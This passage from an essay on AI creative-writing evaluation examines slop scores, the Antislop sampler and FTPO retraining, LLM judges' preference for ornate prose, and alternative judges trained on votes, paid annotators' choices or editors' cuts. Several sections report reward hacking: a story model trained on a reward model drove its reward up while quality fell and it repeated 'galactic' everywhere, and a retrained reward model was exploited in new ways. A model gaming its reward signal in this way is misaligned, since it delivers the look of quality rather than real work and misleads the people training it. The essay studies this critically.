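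Professional writers' preferences don't match NC Bench's overused-language table either. When Surge AI published its Hemingway-bench results, the top three models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They ranked 40th, 41st and 33rd on NC Bench's table. GPT-5.2 ranked 14th there, though Surge AI said it struggled with creative tasks when used through its API. The comparison is rough because it covers only four models and Hemingway-bench also includes business writing, but it gives no sign that avoiding stock words makes a model's writing more appealing to professionals.

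### Plain words that get penalised

Word lists can also penalise good plain prose, because many overused words are ordinary. Paech and colleagues compared the lists of 67 models. "Nodded" was among the 120 most overused words for 73% of them, "leaned" for 82% and "whispered" for 69%. The common three-word sequences include "took deep breath" and "one last time". Consider this invented sentence:

> Nora took a deep breath, leaned on the sink and muttered his name one last time.

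The plain sentence contains four of the listed items in 16 words, or 250 per 1,000 words, though it has no rare words and no metaphor. The sentence in which the kettle is a lighthouse with roots contains none of the listed items, so it scores zero. In a comparison of the two, a penalty on these items would help the purple sentence.

NC Bench's list of 290 words leads to similar accidents. Its detector flagged "warmth" and "silence" in the GPT-5 story, and both words also appear in the overwritten version of Nora's scene. That version would score zero, because two listed words in 48 are enough. If the writer changed them to "heat" and "quiet", and no other word in the scene was on the list, the score would rise to 100, even though overwritten images such as the lighthouse's roots would remain.

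The detector also flagged "familiar" in the same GPT-5 story. Silas, who owns the bar, walks with a hitch "so familiar that the floor felt wrong when she didn't hear it". That clause uses easy words to show how long the two have lived around each other, but it lowered the story's score more than the photographs' patience did.

A fair test of a list would compare how often its items appear in admired and weak stories published before 2022, when no language model could have written them. If the list tracked quality, the admired stories would contain fewer of its items. The nearest evidence comes from Paech and colleagues, who compared the words and phrases that models and human authors overuse. After Google's Gemma 3 12B was trained to avoid its stock phrases, it was closer to the human authors on this measure than any other model they tested. This shows that the model's wording became more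 human, but the comparison didn't measure whether its stories improved.

They also warn that suppressing overused language could remove legitimate dialects or minority styles, and recommend that people review a list before using it. The risk is greatest for a list based on frequency, because a phrase that is normal in one community can be rare in the sample of human writing, and the program may then treat it as a machine's habit.

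### Removing slop from the writer

A developer can stop a model from writing stock phrases instead of marking stories down for them. *Antislop*, which Paech and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes two ways to do this. One is a sampler that works while the model writes, and the other retrains the model.

Both start from a list of patterns that the model uses much more often than people do. A list of 2,000 items for Gemma has 1,000 single words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences. A model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. Banning a phrase by its first token would do a lot of damage, because it would also remove every other word that starts with that token. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", banning it this way removes all the other words that begin with that token too.

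The sampler waits until the model has written the whole banned phrase. It then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the first token and lets the model choose again. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s),

where s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The model then chooses among the tokens that are still reasonably likely compared with the best one.

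In their example, the user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. At a strength of 0.2, its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about 5% of the reduced figure. This is below the 10% cut-off, so the model still writes "tapestry". A developer can therefore discourage a word but let the model use it when nothing else fits.

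At full strength, the sampler suppressed over 8,000 patterns completely, but it slowed text generation by 69% with a list of 1,000 items and by 96% with a list of 8,000.

The retraining method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), makes the change permanent. Each time the sampler goes back, the program records the story so far, the token that would have started the banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

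Training raises the raw scores of the alternatives above that of the rejected token. For each alternative, the loss is

log(1 + e^(m − Δ)),

where Δ is its lead over the rejected token and m is the target lead. If m is 2, the loss is 2.13 when the two are level and 1.31 when the alternative leads by 1. The weight of this loss shrinks as the lead grows, and at a lead of 2 the alternative drops out of the calculation. Two further terms keep the model's other scores close to their original values.

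These limits matter. When the researchers effectively removed the target lead, the model began repeating single words, and its quality score fell from 67.8 to 19.6. With the limits in place, the results were much better:

| Model and number of listed patterns | Patterns removed | Quality score, before and after | Long-story score, before and after | Variety of vocabulary (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
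| Gemma 3 12B, 2,000 | 92% | 67.8 → 68.9 | 51.3 → 47.5 | 101 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 4,000 | 90% | 67.8 → 67.3 | 51.3 → 49.4 | 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 8,000 | 83% | 67.8 → 67.5 | 51.3 → 52.3 | 95 |
| Mistral Small, 1,000 | 89% | 72.9 → 74.6 | 56.0 → 58.4 | 102 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1,000 | 66% | 64.3 → 63.2 | 36.8 → 35.6 | 100 |

The headline 90% figure is about right for Gemma with the shorter lists and for Mistral, but not for Llama, which was more easily damaged and needed gentler training. Quality scores rose or fell by less than two points. Direct preference optimization, a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers, removed about 81% of the patterns from Gemma but lowered its quality score by 5 to 13 points. With the longest list, it also reduced the variety of Gemma's vocabulary by about a quarter.

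### Who judged the quality

Language models produced both quality scores. GPT-5 scored the short pieces from 0 to 20 on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and viewpoint, repetition, and overall quality. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. No person rated the writing, and Paech and colleagues ask others to repeat the quality measurements with human raters.

This makes the evidence circular on the question of ornament. Suppose the retrained model replaces "her voice barely a whisper" with a fresh metaphor that makes no sense. If the judge rewards fresh metaphors even when they make no sense, the score stays the same or rises. GPT-5 is also one of the models that rated Heilig's nonsense highly, and the rubric has no criterion for overwriting that might correct for this.

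The scores are still useful for detecting serious damage. When the researchers banned 8,000 patterns by their first tokens, the writing became repetitive and ungrammatical, and GPT-5's score fell to 28 out of 100. FTPO also didn't shrink the models' vocabulary much, according to a measure that doesn't depend on a judge. The experiments are good evidence that developers can remove stock phrases without breaking a model, but weak evidence that the stories are as good as before. They don't address whether the stories are less purple.

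The results also make it harder to justify using a slop score as a measure of quality. Removing about 90% of the listed patterns barely changed the scores GPT-5 gave. If GPT-5 judged correctly, the patterns had little effect on the quality of a single story. If it judged badly, the main evidence that quality held up is unreliable.

Developers can also use this method to improve a slop score without improving anything else. The code is public, and it replaces a banned phrase with another likely continuation, whether or not it suits the scene. The researchers' pipeline can repeat the search after the first round of bans to catch overused patterns that have replaced the old ones, which a leaderboard with a fixed list would miss.

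### What editors mean when they call a text slop

The study by Shaib and colleagues gives some idea of what a word count misses. The researchers tested which of seven kinds of fault were associated with the copy-editors' overall verdicts on news articles and answers to search queries.

All seven did. The strongest predictors across both kinds of text were irrelevance (a coefficient of 0.06), low information density (0.05) and problems with tone (0.05). Poor coherence also predicted the verdict in news articles, while factual errors and structural problems mattered most in answers to queries.

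Needlessly complex words and flowery wordiness both count as problems of tone, so the editors' verdicts partly reflected ornament. But an editor also needs to know whether a paragraph belongs in the article and informs the reader, which no list of words can establish. For fiction, an equivalent question is whether readers can infer from the kettle that somebody has just left the house.

The link between faults and verdicts comes partly from the procedure. Editors gave their overall verdict first, and were told to highlight faults if they had called the text slop. We would expect more marked faults in those texts even if the verdict had been a guess. The study supports the view that readers object to more than vocabulary, but none of the texts was a story, so it doesn't show how much each fault matters in fiction.

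When the researchers tried to predict the verdicts automatically, features of sentence structure worked best, ahead of vocabulary. The best program would rank a random slop text above a random acceptable one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error was 9 points, so sentence structure may not actually be the best predictor. Even the best program would be a poor basis for a penalty.

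Language models did badly too. With the editors' guide in its prompt, GPT-5 called 8% of the texts slop, while people called 34% of them slop. It found only 12% of the texts that people had labelled slop. Its agreement with people (a kappa of 0.01) is no worse than the editors' agreement with one another, so we can't conclude that it has worse judgment than an editor. But it was clearly more lenient, which is another reason for caution about *Antislop*, where GPT-5 scored the quality of the short pieces.

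### The case for showing the score anyway

A slop score can be worth showing even if it doesn't measure quality, because it captures phrases that are harmless in one story but tiresome when repeated across many. A judge that reads one story at a time can't detect that repetition. According to Paech and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.1 used forms of "eyes never leaving" 102 times and "voice barely a whisper" 62 times in its responses to 96 prompts.

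*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* makes the related criticism that benchmarks in general consider each output in isolation, so they neither measure nor penalize repetition across outputs. A count across many stories measures at least part of that repetition. For a novelist who uses a model every day, less repetition is an improvement even if no single page gets better.

Keeping the count separate from the rating also makes both easier to interpret. *Slop detection, not AI detection*, by the maker of an editing tool called Slopcheck, argues for this separation. The tool reports stylistic patterns separately from substance because a draft can contain many of a model's habits and still make a sound argument, or contain few and have no substance. The maker adds that forbidding another word doesn't necessarily improve the method. This is a toolmaker's opinion rather than a test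 result, but it fits the examples above, where the stock phrases and the bad metaphors were in different sentences.

Developers also have less reason to game a score that is only displayed. They can raise a model's place on NC Bench just by removing the listed words. On EQ-Bench, removing them improves the slop column but raises the rating only if the judge prefers the new version. The column therefore stays somewhat more informative, at least until developers start advertising low slop scores.

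EQ-Bench also warns readers, in a passage the Qiita guide quotes, that the judge "has its own taste & biases" and that there is no substitute for reading the stories. Someone choosing a model can use the slop column to rule out repetitive ones, then read a few of the highest-rated stories to see whether the metaphors make sense. A low slop score is misleading only if readers take it as evidence that the benchmark has controlled the judge's preference for ornate prose.

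## What works better than penalising words?

Training a judge on professional writers' edits is the most promising alternative, because an editor who cuts a metaphor shows the judge what was wrong with the sentence. Developers can also train judges on readers' preferences, or divide the judging among critics that each look for one fault. Some of these methods have increased judges' agreement with readers, but none of the studies measured whether its method reduces the bias towards ornate prose. Researchers could test this with a benchmark of a few hundred short scenes and a small panel of writers.

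### Training on Reddit votes

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from pairs of Reddit stories. They kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes, and pairs whose vote counts differed by at least 25%. The story with more upvotes also had to be the newer one, so that it couldn't have won by being online longer.

The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training. A small model trained on over a million pairs without this balancing scored only about 70% on the balanced test and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The best models trained on the balanced pairs scored 78%, five points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training.

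The researchers didn't balance the pairs for ornament, so if voters like showy prose, the trained models will have learned to favour it too. In a separate analysis of the votes, winning stories more often contained a protagonist's detailed inner thoughts, stories about storytelling, and witty dialogue. Losing stories more often had long stretches of world-building or vivid descriptions of pain and death. None of the ten published features concerns rare words or metaphor. A simple model using features of this kind predicted only 61% of the votes, so voters also respond to things the analysis missed.

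The method that removed the length bias might also work for ornament. Researchers could discard pairs until the more ornate story won half the time. But they would need a good measure of ornament and would lose some pairs in which the more ornate story deserved to win.

Another limit of pooled votes, according to *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, is that preference datasets predict what is popular on average and ignore differences between readers. A model trained on such votes learns a single compromise between readers who want lyrical sentences and readers who skip them.

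High agreement with votes also doesn't make a judge safe to train on. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used LitBench's reward model to train a story-writing model for 200 steps. The reward kept rising, but the trained model's score on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A language model assigns the EQ-Bench scores, but readers can see the repetition for themselves.

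Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate judge can be worse for training writing models. They trained a large judge that agreed with 79% of LitBench's votes, then used its verdicts to train and test smaller judges. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writing models reached a higher peak rating when trained with judges that answered immediately. The large judge supplied those ratings, so people might have ranked the writing models differently.

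### Training on paid readers' choices

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences from 11 trained annotators instead of Reddit voters. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by language models, ranging from poems and stories to product reviews. Annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

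The annotators' instructions partly address purple prose. The criteria include whether the text reads fluently or sacrifices fluency for "overly ornate or complex sentences", and one example of awkward word choice is "quantum" in a non-scientific text. But the criteria also reward "stylistic flair", and the researchers don't report whether the winning texts were more or less ornate than the losing ones.

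The best reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, chose the winner in 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. The best untrained judge in English, Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 68.7%. Ying and colleagues attribute the reward model's success to the reasoning it writes before its verdict, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two other reward models that reason in the same way scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. In LitBench, training models to reason first lowered their accuracy from 78% to 72%.

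Some of the 81.8% may also reflect length, since a judge that simply preferred longer texts would get some credit for recognising good writing. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. A few very long winners account for much of that gap, but the medians still differ, at 962 and 792 words.

The untrained judges did much better on poems than on scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 80% of the English poems correctly but only 35% of the scripts, and OpenAI's o3 judged 72% and 22% correctly. A preference for lyrical language could explain this gap, because script dialogue usually has to sound like speech. Other differences between the genres could also explain it, such as the stage directions that annotators looked for in scripts. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 23 English scripts, so the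 exact figures are unreliable.

### Learning from an editor's cuts

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained scorers on professional writers' revisions. They trained on 1,000 of the 1,282 machine-written paragraphs from an editing study that Chakrabarty and colleagues had published a year earlier. Each paragraph has an edited version and a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

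In one paragraph, a narrator waits in a car during a storm. The editor cut "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart" and left "The rain intensified." After this and other edits, the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

Such an edit teaches restraint directly because most of the text stays the same. Suppose a scorer adds up weighted features of a text. The difference between its scores for the two versions is then

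score(edited) − score(draft) = Σ wᵢ × (change in feature i).

Features that the editor left alone, such as the plot, don't affect which version scores higher. If the editor only removed a metaphor, the scorer can score the edited version higher only by giving that kind of metaphor a negative weight or by favouring shorter texts. In a pair of Reddit stories, the plot, jokes and metaphors all differ, so the scorer can predict the winner by rewarding any of them.

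The best scorer was a fairly small model, ModernBERT-Large. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on five collections of paired texts, and Fein and colleagues later ran their Reddit-trained model on the same collections. The table shows how often each scorer chose the text that counts as better.

| Texts compared | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit votes | o3, untrained | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
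| Machine drafts and edited versions, ranked by writers | 72.6% | 47.8% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| *New Yorker* stories and machine stories, ranked by experts | 80.6% | 47.2% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Famous authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Famous authors and machine imitations | 99.8% | 50.2% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Chatbot answers, ranked by users' votes | 51.0% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

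The top row is the most relevant to purple prose. Both untrained judges usually preferred the version that professional writers liked less, and a model trained on Reddit votes performed only at about chance. The scorer trained on edits did much better, though it had the advantage of training on other paragraphs from the same collection.

The scorer averages 74.3% over the five rows, 10 points above o3. But part of that lead may come from recognising machine-written text. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, got every pair in the fourth row right, though it wasn't designed to judge quality. Without that row, the scorer's lead over o3 shrinks to about 4 points.

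Another test gave better evidence that the scorer is useful. A model produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and the scorer picked the one it rated highest. Nine professional writers ranked this revision against the draft and a randomly chosen revision. The scorer's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The writers' preferences matched the scorer's ratings in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when the ratings differed by more than a point.

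None of this isolates the effect of purple prose, which accounted for only a small share of the original edits. The scorer could do well by learning to mark down clichés and needless explanation. The researchers have already applied the edits to test paragraphs one at a time and found that each raised the scorer's median score by about 0.2. The writers had labelled their edits by type, so the next step is to calculate this rise for the purple-prose edits alone.

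A scorer trained only on cuts could also learn to give all ornament low scores, including Nabokov's. For a later version, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, scored 10 each, and 80 by published writers from graduate programmes, scored 7.5 each. These are examples of good writing that no editor had to fix. A more direct remedy would be to include edits in which a writer replaced a flat phrase with a metaphor that works.

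### Critics that look for one fault

The easiest remedy is to describe better taste in the judge's prompt. A prompt in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tells Claude Opus 4.1 that it generally doesn't appreciate clichés, explicit philosophical musings or "other over-wrought elements". But a judge can notice a fault and still decide that a story's merits outweigh it, as EQ-Bench's grader did with the story about starting college.

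The 2026 blog post *On Slop* proposes giving each fault to a separate critic. Its author had a model rewrite a paragraph five times from a summary, and a single grader chose the best rewrite. The grader's choice was worse than the original. In a larger blind comparison, the author preferred human-written text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while the grader did so in 5%.

The author then replaced the grader with two tools. One is a program that counts signs of machine style. The other is a panel of language-model critics, each of which hunts for one kind of faulty thinking and reports nothing else. A model revises the text under three rules:

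1. When a critic flags a sentence, the writer model gets detailed feedback and rewrites it.
2. If the rewrite raises the count of machine-style signs, the program rejects it and the model tries again.
3. The critics narrow their focus as the draft improves.

After six rounds, the count is usually at or near zero. The critics almost always find something else to object to, but hardly any of the remaining faults are serious.

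In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the revised versions clearly beat a leading model's single rewrites and did about as well as the human originals. The author was the only rater, though, and had seen some of the originals before. The author also calls the revised paragraph "a bit flat" and says the month's experiments cost about $300.

The post doesn't measure ornateness bias, and its texts are essays. The count that falls to zero still mostly measures stock wording, so the critics are the new part. They could help with fiction because each objection leads to a rewrite, however the other critics rate the atmosphere. One critic could check what the reader learns from each metaphor about the thing it describes. Another could list the events and flag any that the style obscures, such as somebody having just left Nora's house.

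Narrow critics can also be too literal. One objected to the final paragraph because traits can't "see" their tails come apart. That critic would probably reject the kettle's roots, but it might also reject "The barn remembered", from Moëll's imitation of Toni Morrison. A narrow task doesn't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-5 did poorly when Saakyan and colleagues asked it to find expressions that didn't fit their context.

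Baldo and colleagues apply a similar idea during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. If it finds one, it writes a penalty for it. A smaller model checks every new story against the current penalties, and the reward becomes

reward = LitBench score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled stories still triggers it. The writer scored 60.5 on EQ-Bench at the end of training with this method, and 54.8 without it.

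The language model wrote 16 penalties for stories. The earliest was for pseudo-profound dialogue, in which characters exchange contradictory lines that only sound deep. Others cover inflated cosmic stakes and sentimental epilogues that close with a poetic one-liner. These faults resemble purple prose, but no penalty mentions rare words or crowded metaphors. Either the stories had few such words and metaphors, or the model that wrote the penalties didn't treat them as faults. The researchers didn't measure how ornate the stories were, so we can't tell which.

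The same study suggests that correcting a reward model once isn't enough. In a separate task involving counselling conversations, the researchers retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that showed the bad habits they had found. The next model they trained with it learned to exploit it in mostly different ways. A reward model retrained to stop favouring metaphors might likewise start to reward another kind of showy writing.

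### A check that any benchmark could add

People who run leaderboards can measure how biased their current judge is without waiting for a better one. Part of the check can be simple. Before using seven small models as judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, gave each model 60 pairs, each consisting of a story and the same words in random order. To pass, a model had to prefer the real story in at least 80% of pairs.

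All seven models passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, the two models without post-training passed and the five with it failed, including one that chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. These models have 7 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the judges that leaderboards use, but the result shows why a check should use a leaderboard's exact prompt.

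Scrambled words are also easier to reject than Heilig's nonsense, which is grammatical and uses an impressive vocabulary. A check for ornateness bias should include nonsense of that kind, along with plain and ornate versions of the same story, as in the missing experiment. The following design is only an illustration, and its numbers are suggestions. It assumes a panel of five professional writers.

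| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 60 plain scenes, each with a grammatical but senseless ornate version | The judge prefers the plain scene in at least 57 pairs |
| Purple prose | 200 plain scenes of about 300 words, each with a purple version | The judge picks the purple version in at most 14 more scenes than the panel's majority does |
| Ornament that works | The same 200 plain scenes, each with a good ornate version | The judge picks the ornate version in at most 14 fewer scenes than the panel's majority does |
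| Real matches | 100 pairs of stories by models on the leaderboard | The judge agrees with individual writers at most 10 points less often than they agree with each other |

A judge can make up to three mistakes and still pass the nonsense test. A judge that chooses correctly 99% of the time would almost always pass, while one that is right 90% of the time would pass about once in seven attempts. If a benchmark scores texts out of ten instead of comparing them, the judge must score the nonsense lower than the plain scene.

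The purple-prose test uses 200 scenes, and a judge passes if it prefers the purple version in at most 14 more scenes (7% of the total) than the panel does. If the panel prefers the purple version in 40 scenes, the judge may prefer it in up to 54. A judge whose true rate of preferring purple prose matches the panel's would pass about 92% of the time, while one whose true rate is 15 percentage points higher would pass about 5% of the time.

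The test that uses effective ornament checks for overcorrection. A judge told to penalise metaphor could pass the two tests above it by always choosing the plain version, but it would fail this one if the panel often preferred the ornate version.

The real matches show whether good results on specially written scenes carry over to the leaderboard. If two writers agree on 70% of the pairs, the judge has to agree with a typical writer on at least 60%. With 100 pairs, the judge's rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a narrow failure is a reason to add more pairs before replacing the judge. The benchmark's organisers should repeat this test whenever they change the judge or its prompt, and every few months because new models have new writing habits.

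Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $100 for ranking ten sets of three short texts. At that rate, having a panel of five writers rank the three versions of 200 scenes would cost $10,000, or $2,000 per writer. The 100 real matches might add $8,000 if each story had 700 words. Paying professional writers to write the scenes would add more. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* objects that human ratings are slow and expensive, and that some raters secretly use AI. Using a small panel of known writers, working under supervision, reduces the risk of secret AI use.

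The organisers could reuse the scenes and the panel's rankings for every new judge, so most of the work would be in the first round. They would have to keep the scenes private and replace some regularly.
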